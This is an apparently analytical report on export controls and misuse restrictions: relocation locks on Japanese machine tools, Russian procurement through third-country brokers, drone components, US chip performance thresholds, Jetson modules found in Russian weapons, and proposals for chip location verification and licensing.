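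The threat of a cut-off also works best if buyers who follow the rule can count on getting their parts. China has used its control over supply for other purposes too. Stan (2026), in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, describes rare earths as possible leverage in a dispute over whether Americans may import Chinese robots. A robot maker could keep all its promises about military use and still lose its magnets because of that dispute. It would then have less reason to keep those promises and a strong reason to buy magnets elsewhere.

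New suppliers will take time to appear, and demand may outpace them. CRU Group's *Robots can widen the projected rare earth supply deficit* (2026) forecasts that humanoid robots will add to a rare earth shortage that analysts already predict. A tighter market would give magnet producers more influence over which companies can build robots in large numbers. Producers could use that influence to enforce a restriction on how robots are used, but only against manufacturers that need regular deliveries, and only while the producers check what those manufacturers build and keep supplying those that comply.

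## Export controls on machine tools and drone parts

Machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts for robots, drones and missiles, can carry a lock that stops them from working after they are moved. Some Japanese makers began fitting these locks before any rule required them. Magnets contain nothing that would let their makers trace them.

### How a component control works

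Governments control machine tools because the same machine can do civilian and military work. In a June 2025 briefing, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the example of a machine that cuts car parts but could also make centrifuges for enriching uranium.

Export controls start with a list of goods defined by technical thresholds. One entry in Japan's rules, published in English by Japanese Law Translation, covers flow-forming machines, which use rollers to press metal into thin-walled tubes. It applies to machines that can be controlled by computer and have three or more rollers. An exporter can check this against a data sheet without knowing anything about the buyer. Thresholds also give makers a reason to design products just below them, as drive makers did by limiting their drives to 599 Hz.

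If a product is on the list, the exporter must generally apply for a licence. This requires finding out who will use the product and whether the law bars that user, according to *War Machine* (2024), a study by the American research group C4ADS of how Russia obtains machine tools.

The buyer then signs a statement about how the machine will be used. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice to customers from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, reproduces several of these statements. In one, the buyer promises not to use the machine to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles, and to get the supplier's agreement before sending it abroad. Another limits the machine to civil use. A buyer who signed only the first could make artillery shells without breaking the promise about use.

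The hardest part of enforcing export controls is checking on goods after delivery. The exporter's government has no authority in the buyer's country, and a signed promise doesn't physically prevent anyone from moving a machine.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar lists

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee set up in 1949. Any member could block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

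CoCom's best-known failure was the sale of large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the machines, which could shape submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers. The Japanese licence application described a simpler machine that the rules allowed. An employee of a trading company reported the sale, which became a scandal in 1987, and the US Congress penalised both companies. Many American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but others pointed out that the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

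CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members agree on common lists, but each decides for itself which exports to license. Russia was a founding member, and China never joined. As C4ADS notes, members can enforce the lists as strictly or loosely as they like, so buyers can look for the country with the weakest enforcement. Governments may also go further than the lists. For example, the EU's rules on Russia cover most or all computer-controlled machine tools, while the Wassenaar entries set narrow technical criteria.

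### A machine that stops when someone moves it

A maker can investigate the first buyer of a machine but may never learn that the machine was resold. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* describes a hypothetical dealer who, acting for a client in Iran, offers a lawful workshop in Eastern Europe a 25% premium for its machine, no questions asked.

The Japanese maker Yamazaki Mazak responded with a relocation detector. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that moving a machine trips the detector, and the machine won't restart until someone enters a pass code from Mazak. Each move requires a different code, and a new machine needs one at installation. Mazak said it would put the device in every new machine.

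Mazak expected to lose some business over the detector. Brian Papke, who ran its American company, acknowledged that buyers might worry about resale value. But the parent company's president, Tomohisa Yamazaki, had made the detector a personal initiative. Vernyi thought the motive was principle rather than profit, though he expected Mazak to benefit if competitors followed. Makers also had legal reasons to worry about where their products ended up. In June 2007, Mitutoyo, which makes measuring instruments, was fined about $350,000 and banned from exporting certain products for three years.

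DMG Mori, another large maker, uses satellite positioning. DMG MORI's *Export Control* says its export-control staff first register the site's coordinates and the name of the employee who will visit. The employee takes a second reading at the site, and the machine is unlocked only if the coordinates match. The visit lets DMG Mori check the machine's location itself, whereas a maker that relies on a pass code alone may have to trust the customer.

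The company states on that page that all its machines have the device. In a response to media allegations, DMG MORI (2024) said it was still "expanding the installation" of such devices and could not rule out that third parties had taken its machines to Russia illegally. Older machines presumably do not have the device.

In its 2024 notice, JMTBA asks customers to contact the supplier before they sell, move or export a machine, and also if they go bankrupt, merge with another company, scrap the machine or have to evacuate it in a disaster. Machines with a detector carry a plate warning that relocation or strong vibration will stop them. An earthquake or a knock from a forklift could presumably also stop a machine that is being used lawfully.

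### How the lock became part of the rules

METI first relaxed a rule for machines fitted with a detector, then made the detector mandatory for some sales. Under its November 2009 notice, the customer's pledge could allow moves within the same country without the exporter's prior consent if the machine had a detector and its owner and user stayed the same. In March 2014, METI began requiring the detector on controlled machines sold into dealers' stock in a large group of countries, because the final customer isn't known at the time of sale.

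The makers thought this reasonable for China and India. But in February 2015, an industry committee petitioned METI to exempt seven places, including Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam, where dealers had previously held stock without detectors. The committee argued that Japanese makers already had to do more than Western competitors to track exported machines. In 2025, METI made machines with detectors eligible for a simpler bulk licence when exported to certain countries.

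In a joint petition of October 2021, Japan's machine tool builders' association (JMTBA) and CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, told METI that machine tools accounted for most breaches of end-user pledges. They asked METI not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach if the detector had tripped, arguing that a machine that can't cut metal poses no security risk. The argument is fair as long as the machine stays locked. The petition doesn't give the number of breaches or of machines that detectors had stopped, so it is weak evidence of how well the detectors work.

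A relocation detector doesn't detect what a machine is making, so a factory could switch from car parts to missile parts without triggering it. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (Steblivskyi and Liemienov, 2026) reproduces a 2017 photograph of rows of Japanese Okuma machines at the Kalashnikov arms plant. If Okuma had approved the plant as the installation site, a detector would not have stopped the machines from working there.

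Mazak's detector also depends on the machine normally staying in one place. A large lathe may stand on the same floor for years, so moving it is unusual enough to justify a check. A walking robot would trigger such a detector constantly, so it would need something more like a geofence.

### Brokers in third countries

C4ADS compared Russian customs records with company registers, procurement contracts and court files to trace how foreign machine tools reached Russian arms makers after February 2022. Most came through brokers in countries that had not committed to sanctions against Russia. The main brokers were in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

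Some brokers supplied the Russian subsidiaries of companies that had announced they were leaving the country. Gühring, a German maker of drill bits and milling cutters, said in May 2022 that it would stop doing business with Russian companies. Its Moscow subsidiary then received at least 979 shipments containing Gühring products from a group of Turkish companies by July 2023. Gühring told C4ADS that the Russian government would not let it sell the subsidiary and that it no longer had any influence there.

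Other brokers supplied independent Russian distributors. An Emirati company called Amegino directed a Chinese company, ELE Technology, to ship machines made by Japan's Tsugami to AMG, a distributor in Moscow. C4ADS's records mostly cover the last stage of a machine's journey, so they contain little about how the machines reached the brokers. The study also leaves out smuggling and has little on machines from Chinese makers.

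Governments can blacklist brokers, but registering a new company is quick. *"Lost" Machines* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, dates ELE's registration to 14 April 2022, seven weeks after the full-scale invasion began. By September 2025, METI had banned exports to 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, including 31 in China and 10 in Turkey.

### The missing Tsugami machines

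In August 2025, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, announced the results of a METI investigation into Tsugami. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that more than 300 precision machines went missing after Tsugami sold them to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia. METI ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting the machines in Russia.

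These figures come from an official of a country at war with Russia, and StateWatch repeats them from the same source. In a more general reply to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reported in *Yen don't stink*, METI acknowledged that Japanese equipment, including metalworking machines, was reaching Russia through third countries.

The Insider also obtained customs records, which are better evidence of the scale. Shipments of Tsugami machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024. If only half of the 2024 total was spent on machines, at an assumed $100,000 each, Russia would have received 310 that year. The 30 that investigators traced are therefore probably a small share of the Tsugami machines in Russia.

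No public account of the case establishes whether the missing machines had relocation detectors. Vlasiuk said that nobody could disable the machines remotely, but they could still have had detectors, because a detector like Mazak's works inside the machine and needs no network connection. If the machines had working detectors, their new owners should have needed a code from the maker to use them.

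Some of the Tsugami machines on sale were probably too old to have such a device. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* found that ELE was offering models from 2001 and 2005, which predate American Machinist's description of Mazak's device as the first of its kind. But old machines can explain only a small part of the trade, since The Insider found that just 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used.

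A more likely explanation for many of them is that Tsugami also manufactures in China. StateWatch's journalists posed as buyers for a Russian maker of radar equipment and wrote to a Chinese dealer. The dealer eventually said it couldn't supply machines made in Japan, but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary without asking for details about the customer. A machine made and sold in China doesn't pass through Japanese customs, so METI can't require a detector as a condition of an export licence. A company can still apply its own rules abroad, and DMG Mori says it now uses the same checks for machines it makes in China, India, Europe and the United States.

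Tsugami could lose a lot of business if it makes buying harder in China. More than 100,000 of the roughly 200,000 machines it has delivered worldwide went there, and StateWatch, citing the Financial Times, puts China's share of its 2023 sales at over 60%. Inspections alone would struggle to cover that many machines. If 300 of 100,000 machines were missing, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would expect to find three missing, whereas a lock checks every machine fitted with it.

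The trade was easy to see once the goods entered Russia. In 2024 one importer, AMG, bought 87% of the Tsugami goods, and ELE had shipped $49 million worth before the United States sanctioned the company that October. A Ukrainian official had warned about the trade in 2023, but METI only began its investigation in 2025, after two years of large deliveries.

### What the controls changed in Russia

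Russia buys far more machine tools than it did before the war. *対ロシア経済制裁に対応した工作機械産業、レアアース産業の動き* (2026), a study by ROTOBO, a Japanese association for trade with Russia and its neighbours, combines UN trade data with figures from a Russian market research firm.

| Russian imports | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All machine tools | $991 million | $2.51 billion |
| Machining centres, which combine several cutting operations | 1,710 machines | 7,412 machines |
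| China's share of all machine tools, by value | 24% | 75% |

Measured by quantity, the controls failed to keep machine tools out of Russia. Russian makers of firearms, ammunition and missiles took an estimated 25% of the machine tools delivered in the country in 2024.

The effect on quality is harder to measure. In 2018, the average machining centre that Russia imported cost about $535,000 from Germany, $364,000 from Japan and $66,000 from China. By 2023, the average Chinese one still cost only about $69,000. ROTOBO infers from these prices that Chinese machines have not fully replaced the best German and Japanese ones. It acknowledges that this is a simple comparison, and Chinese makers may also sell equally good machines for less.

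Foreign makers also stopped servicing the machines they had sold. Many Russian factories had depended heavily on outside help to plan production and program their machines. ROTOBO concludes that some machines must have stopped working and that factories can't run the rest as well as before. This conclusion is plausible, but it is the judgement of someone who knew Russian factories before the war, and the study has no count of idle machines.

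In many of the Chinese machines, the computer that directs movement comes from Fanuc of Japan or Siemens of Germany. Both companies can lawfully sell these controllers to Chinese manufacturers. Steblivskyi and Liemienov of StateWatch identified such machines in videos from Russian factories. A distributor had sold the machines under its own brand names. The researchers' article appeared in a Ukrainian outlet and drew on documents from Ukraine's armed forces.

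Siemens said it had delivered no sanctioned goods to Russia but couldn't always rule out goods arriving there without its knowledge. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* (November 2026) reports that a Chinese company under EU sanctions showed a machine with a Fanuc controller at a Moscow trade fair that year. It is not known when Fanuc made the controller or how the Chinese company got it.

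Steblivskyi and Liemienov argue that only the makers of the controllers can disrupt this trade. There are few of them, and a relocation lock in the controller would be present in any machine a Chinese company built around it. But Fanuc and Siemens sell to thousands of Chinese firms, and somebody would have to approve every installation and move. Russia is also working on replacements. In May 2026, a former DMG Mori factory in Ulyanovsk exhibited copies of two Western machines with a Russian controller. But by ROTOBO's count, Russia made only 374 machining centres in 2024, about 5% of the number it imported.

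### Drone parts

Small electronic parts are much harder to control. In 2023, Japan and its partners published a list of product types based on parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons in Ukraine. After an update in February 2024, it covered 50 types. METI's *ロシア向け輸出禁止措置と「Common High Priority Items」等の輸出における注意について* (2023) sorts them by importance. Four types, including integrated circuits, are in the top tier, followed by five types of communications equipment. Lower tiers include transistors, diodes and digital cameras. Many are ordinary parts used in cars, phones or household appliances.

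After a Russian attack on the night of 5 October 2025, Ukrainian President Zelensky said that the attack drones alone had contained 100,688 foreign-made parts, from companies in the United States, China, Taiwan, Europe and elsewhere. Russia had launched 496 drones, so this works out to about 200 parts per drone. Investigators could hardly have counted every part in one night's wreckage, so the figure is presumably an estimate based on drones they had taken apart before. Zelensky also had a reason to stress the number, since he was asking allies for tighter controls. The count includes everything from cheap connectors to the AI processors in some drones, so it is a poor guide to how hard each part would be to replace.

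Export controls by Western countries and Japan have little effect on drones that contain none of their parts, and some of the supply has shifted to Chinese manufacturers. In July 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a new Russian decoy drone whose parts all came from China, nearly half of them from one company. That month, Zelensky also sanctioned five Chinese firms for supplying components for Russia's Shahed-type drones.

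The small size of drone parts makes enforcement harder still. If each drone needs one 2-gram navigation chip, the chips for 30,000 drones would weigh 60 kilograms and fit in a few suitcases. A customs officer who found them would also need to know that they were going to a drone factory, because the same chips could go into delivery vans. By contrast, a single large machine tool can fill a shipping container, and its serial number identifies its manufacturer.

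### Which products a maker can keep track of

| | Precision machine tool | Ordinary drone part |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Few at the highest precision | Often many, with distributors in most countries |
| Price | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars | Often a few dollars |
| Need for service | Installation, repairs and sometimes programming | Usually none |
| Substitutes | Chinese machines, often less precise | Similar parts from other makers |
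| Lock after sale | A relocation detector is affordable | Would usually cost more than the part |

The need for service may matter most, because it brings the customer back to the maker. DMG Mori can send an employee to each site partly because an expensive machine needs a skilled person to install it anyway. A transistor maker has no such reason to visit a drone factory. If independent workshops learn to service a machine without the maker's help, customers have less reason to return to the maker.

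Having few makers helps enforcement only if they apply similar rules. When most Japanese makers fit a relocation detector, a buyer who wants to avoid it can choose a machine from a country whose makers don't. The makers complained about this in 2015, and the growth of Chinese supply has since made the problem more serious.

Relocation detectors probably work best against careless users and small dealers. If a bankrupt firm's administrator sells a machine abroad without reading the contract, the buyer will find that it won't start after the move. A determined individual who needs only one machine can look for an older model without a detector. An organised group can use brokers, buy from makers who don't fit the device, or train people to maintain the machines themselves. Russia has done all of these to some extent, but it had a large arms industry and a government willing to pay for it.

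### Higher costs and delays

Supporters of export controls reply that a control is useful even if some shipments get through, as long as it makes an opponent pay more, wait longer and accept worse equipment.

Russia appears to be paying more for export-controlled goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese prices for these goods rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024 when sold to Russia, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. According to ROTOBO, the average Chinese computer-controlled lathe shipped to Russia cost about $30,300 in 2021 and $48,200 in 2023, a rise of 59%. But ROTOBO thinks Russian customers were also choosing better models, which would raise the average price, so it is uncertain how much of the increase the controls caused.

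Higher prices may not reduce weapons production much. If a lathe costs $18,000 more and makes 20,000 parts during its working life, each part costs 90 cents more. If a drone contains $1,000 worth of foreign electronics, an 87% rise adds $870, which is less than 2% of the cost of a $50,000 drone. A government at war can usually afford these increases, but a criminal group or a small company is more likely to give up.

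Delay could do more damage. If a factory waits six months for a machine that makes 2,000 parts a month, it goes without 12,000 parts unless it can run its other machines longer. A few months can matter a great deal in a war, as with Starlink.

Good evidence of delay is scarce. C4ADS found that a Russian maker of missile launchers had sued Gühring's Moscow subsidiary, formerly Gühring's supplier to the arms industry, for breaching two contracts with a delivery deadline of 5 June 2023. C4ADS suggests that trouble with the Turkish brokers may have caused the breach. But the subsidiary was still receiving goods from them in August, so the breach may have had another cause.

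Anyone who defends an export control on the grounds that it causes delay or extra cost should decide beforehand how much of either would count as success. Otherwise they could call almost any result a success, even if Russia imported four times as many machining centres as before.

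## Chips, export thresholds and location checks

Most drone parts are too cheap to justify a lock or a tracking device. AI processors, however, cost from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars each, and many hold cryptographic keys that let them identify themselves over a network. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed checks for these chips that would not be worthwhile for transistors or magnets.

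Developers train a robot model on data-centre processors, and a computer on the robot then runs it. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on the first GR00T model reports that the main training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on H100 data-centre chips. Running the finished model takes far less computing. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's older Jetson AGX Orin module ran a later version, GR00T N1.5, though the newer Jetson Thor ran it about 2.7 times as fast.

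The finished model is also easy to move. A model with 3 billion parameters at 2 bytes each is 6 GB, which fits on a memory card. Controls on data-centre chips can make a robot model harder to create, but anyone who already has a copy needs only the on-robot computer to run it.

### How US rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, scores chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula, and the 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, repeats it:

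TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of calculations of the form A × B + C per second, in trillions. Data sheets usually count each calculation as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An exporter can therefore usually take the data sheet's figure for operations per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

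NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the advertised speed. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, 1,979 trillion, and multiplies 1,979 by the bit length, 8. The resulting score of 15,832 is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

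For the Jetson T5000, the more powerful Thor module, Maheshwari lists 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. This gives a score of 1,035 × 4 = 4,140, which is 14% below the threshold. The advertised sparse figure of 2,070 trillion would give 8,280, well above the threshold.

| Chip or module | Typical job | Approximate score | Against 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Training large models | 15,832 | Above |
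| RTX 4090 | Gaming, and light fine-tuning of robot models | 5,290 | Above |
| Jetson T5000 | Running models on a robot | 4,140 | Below |
| Jetson T4000 | Running models on a smaller robot | 2,400 | Below |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | Running models on small robots and drones | At most 1,256 | Below |

The last score is an upper limit because it uses NVIDIA's highest advertised speed, 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which includes the speedup from sparsity.

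A buyer could get around a single threshold by combining many smaller chips, so BIS also controls chips that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with the T5000's score of 4,140 would reach that density if its area were less than about 700 square millimetres (4,140 ÷ 5.92).

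The density test does not cover the T5000 because the rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. The same silicon could therefore need a licence in a server but not in a robot. This exemption is the closest the thresholds come to depending on how a chip will be used, and it depends only on the use the maker intends.

### Why robot computers fall below the line

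The threshold is aimed at the training and large-scale running of advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) states that the controls since 2022 have been meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power such models need. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current form of the test. The 2022 version also measured how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections.

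A robot computer is a poor substitute for a training chip. Four T5000s have a slightly higher combined score than one H100, but each reads its memory at 273 GB per second, compared with more than 3,000 for the H100, and a chip can't run at full speed if its data arrives too slowly. The exemption also saves BIS from processing a licence application for every delivery robot.

Makers design to these thresholds, as they did with the 599 Hz limit on motor drives. NVIDIA's H20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit for less powerful data-centre chips. The US government told NVIDIA in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence anyway, so staying below a threshold doesn't guarantee that a chip can be exported without one.

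Robot computers may soon be too powerful for the exemption. According to Maheshwari, Thor has up to 7.5 times the computing performance of the AGX Orin, and a successor would need only 16% more than the T5000 to reach 4,800. Some robot makers can already exceed that score by adding a graphics card. NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for uses that include surgical and humanoid robots, offers up to 5,581 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second with one such card. The Thor module provides 2,070 trillion of these, which leaves 3,511 trillion for the card. Halving that figure and multiplying by 4 bits gives the card a score of about 7,020.

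A card like this might qualify for a licence exception, since it isn't a data-centre product. But if ordinary robot computers start to score above 4,800, BIS will have to raise the threshold, widen the exception or license many harmless robots.

### Jetson modules in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found Jetson modules in Russian weapons since 2025. That June, the electronics expert Serhiy Beskrestnov published photographs of a modified Shahed attack drone. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* calls it the first Shahed confirmed in combat with a camera, a radio control link and an artificial vision module. Operators could reportedly steer it from up to 150 km away.

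Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, then analysed the drone, which was marked MS001. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that the drone kept the older model's flight controller, power supply and navigation system but had a new signal-processing unit built around a Jetson.

A smaller attack drone, the V2U, also had a Jetson Orin. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U had a single satellite-positioning module. HUR thought it probably navigated by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which would keep it on course when Ukrainian forces jammed satellite signals. The drone could also send video to a pilot over the mobile network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider.

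In August 2026, HUR announced that it had found an Nvidia AI module in a larger weapon, the S-71 Monochrome air-launched cruise missile. Slashdot's *Ukraine Finds Nvidia AI Chip In New Russian Missile* reports that the module was among 35 components HUR had newly identified in Russian weapons. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that investigators identified the module from markings on the chip.

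Investigators had the wreckage and published photographs, so there is strong evidence that the weapons contained these modules. There is weaker evidence about what the modules did. A Ukrainian official described the MS001 as able to identify targets by itself, while HUR's technical analysis referred to "potential AI capabilities". A Jetson can recognise vehicles, match terrain or compress video, and its presence doesn't show which it was doing.

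There seems to be no public count of the modules found or used. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia* cites an estimate by US investigators that about $17 million worth of NVIDIA hardware reached Russia through unofficial channels in 2023. At an assumed $700 each, that would pay for about 24,000 Jetson modules. The true number must be lower if the total includes other NVIDIA products, and the estimate doesn't cover supplies after 2023.

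NVIDIA responded in 2025 that Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, and that it doesn't sell them in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes NVIDIA's promise to cut off any distributor it finds violating US export controls. After Ukraine reported finding Jetson hardware in a Russian missile, NVIDIA said that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels," according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

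The two replies are consistent, but the second implies that the first can achieve little. NVIDIA can stop supplying a distributor, but it has no contract with someone who buys a used module from a university. The missile's module also can't have been old stock from NVIDIA's Russian business, because it was an Orin NX 16GB, which came out a year after NVIDIA closed its Russian offices in 2022.

ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes HUR's conclusion that finding the module shows the need for tighter sanctions. Lowering the performance threshold would be the wrong way to tighten them, because separate US rules already made it illegal to send these modules to Russia. A reply in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread started by christopher.wallwork on NVIDIA's developer forum, places an older industrial Jetson in category 5A992.c, which covers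 mass-market products with encryption. Buyers in most countries can get such products without a licence, and Russian buyers can obtain them through those countries.

To cover the Orin NX, BIS would have to cut the threshold from 4,800 to roughly 1,200, which would also cover many ordinary gaming cards. Even then, customs officers would have as much trouble stopping these modules as they have stopping other small drone parts.

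### Measuring a chip's distance

Location verification would let a government or a maker check where a chip is after the sale. Brass and Aarne (2024), researchers who proposed a version in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would place trusted servers around the world. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that the maker put inside it, and sends the signature back.
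3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key. The chip can't have prepared its answer in advance, because the number was random.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can't be farther away than this:

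maximum distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is probably below 1,000 km, but the higher limit is safer because some links use radio.

Delays from cables, network equipment and the signing itself can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method can therefore prove that a chip is close to a server, but a slow response proves very little about where the chip is. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to respond, it could be up to 4,500 km away. It might be in southern China, or in Singapore on a bad connection. Using more servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the distance limit for every server.

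The method is too coarse to settle some legal questions. A two-millisecond response puts a chip within 300 km of Singapore, and that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The method also locates the key rather than the chip, so the result is valid only if the key stays inside the hardware. Above all, someone in another country can still use a chip over the internet even if it is where its owner said it would be.

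For robots, the bigger difficulty is that a chip must be online to respond to a location check. A data centre is always connected, so a missed response is a good reason to investigate. A robot or a stored missile may be offline for weeks. At best, investigators could learn from a module's last response where it disappeared, which could help them find a dishonest dealer but not stop the weapon.

### Congress and NVIDIA's own software

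The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory in the United States. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location mechanism on export-controlled AI chips and products that contain them. Exporters would have to report chips that were outside their approved location or had been tampered with.

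Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for that year's defence bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* describes those efforts as waiting for the president's approval. Until Congress agrees on a final text, it is uncertain whether the defence bill will include a location requirement.

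Even if the Chip Security Act became law as introduced, it would not cover the modules in Russian drones. It applies to chips in the controlled categories, and the Jetson Orin and Thor modules score too low to fall into them. Extending it to every robot computer would require checking millions of cheap devices, including those in people's homes.

NVIDIA has built location-checking software that customers can choose whether to install. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's location partly from the time the chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, starting with Blackwell data-centre chips. NVIDIA describes it as a tool for monitoring large fleets of processors, including their location, power use and errors, and says it does not let NVIDIA control customers' machines.

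Careful operators may well want location-checking software, because it would alert them to theft or a dishonest contractor, but smugglers have no reason to install it. The software could become a misuse restriction only if a law, licence or sales contract required it.

### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers would go further and build chips that stop working without permission. Petrie (2024) described a design called offline licensing, in which a chip needs an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence is a signed file, so the chip can check it without a permanent connection, as a device checks signed firmware. The licence can also limit how many operations the chip performs. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 12 days at full speed.

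*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, also examines a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Someone could use a few chips but would find it hard to join thousands into a training cluster.

Both designs restrict the amount of computing, which is a reasonable proxy for the danger of training a very large model but a bad one for the misuse of a robot. Following a person takes the same amount of computing whether the robot carries a rifle or a searchlight. The licence issuer could refuse to renew a known offender's licence, but would need to learn of the offence from another source.

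A chip could also identify a model before running it by calculating a hash of the weights and comparing it with an approved list. This is more promising because it could stop an owner from replacing a planner that refuses misuse with one that doesn't. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so every customer who taught a robot a new task would need fresh approval.

The main security objection to a licensing system is that anyone who disrupted the licensing service could stop all the chips that depend on it. A firmware signing key likewise gives attackers one target that affects every device. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building such controls into chips would be a gift to hackers. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

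Foreign buyers who fear a remote shutdown also have a reason to look for another supplier, as Starlink's users do. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that the chip had them.

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) support controls of this kind and argue that phones and data-centre chips already contain much of the necessary technology, such as secure start-up. They would use it to verify limited facts without exposing customers' data, though they accept that it needs strengthening against owners with physical access. This answers the worry about privacy better than the one about shutdown. A chip that needs a licence can fail while a surgical robot is working, whereas one that only reports its location can at worst reveal information. Reber's objection is therefore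 much stronger against compulsory licences than against NVIDIA's own read-only software.

### The rule on rented computing power

Export licences traditionally cover goods that cross a border, but a Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia without moving them. According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

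According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a controlled chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means access to a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between linked buildings.

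The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips, even if the present owner wasn't part of the original sale. Operators that already provided this much power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

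The same rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on. Some sales to American-owned customers are exempt. BIS had already confirmed in May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends on who the customer is as well as where the chip is going.

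The supplier and the data centre are responsible for checking identity. Under a January 2026 rule (BIS, 2026), a company that exports some advanced chips to China must limit its shipments there to half of what it ships to US customers, and the recipient must screen its remote users. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the application must list remote users connected to any of eight countries, including China and Russia. The test confirms what the chips can do and the list identifies who will use them, but neither shows what those users will train.

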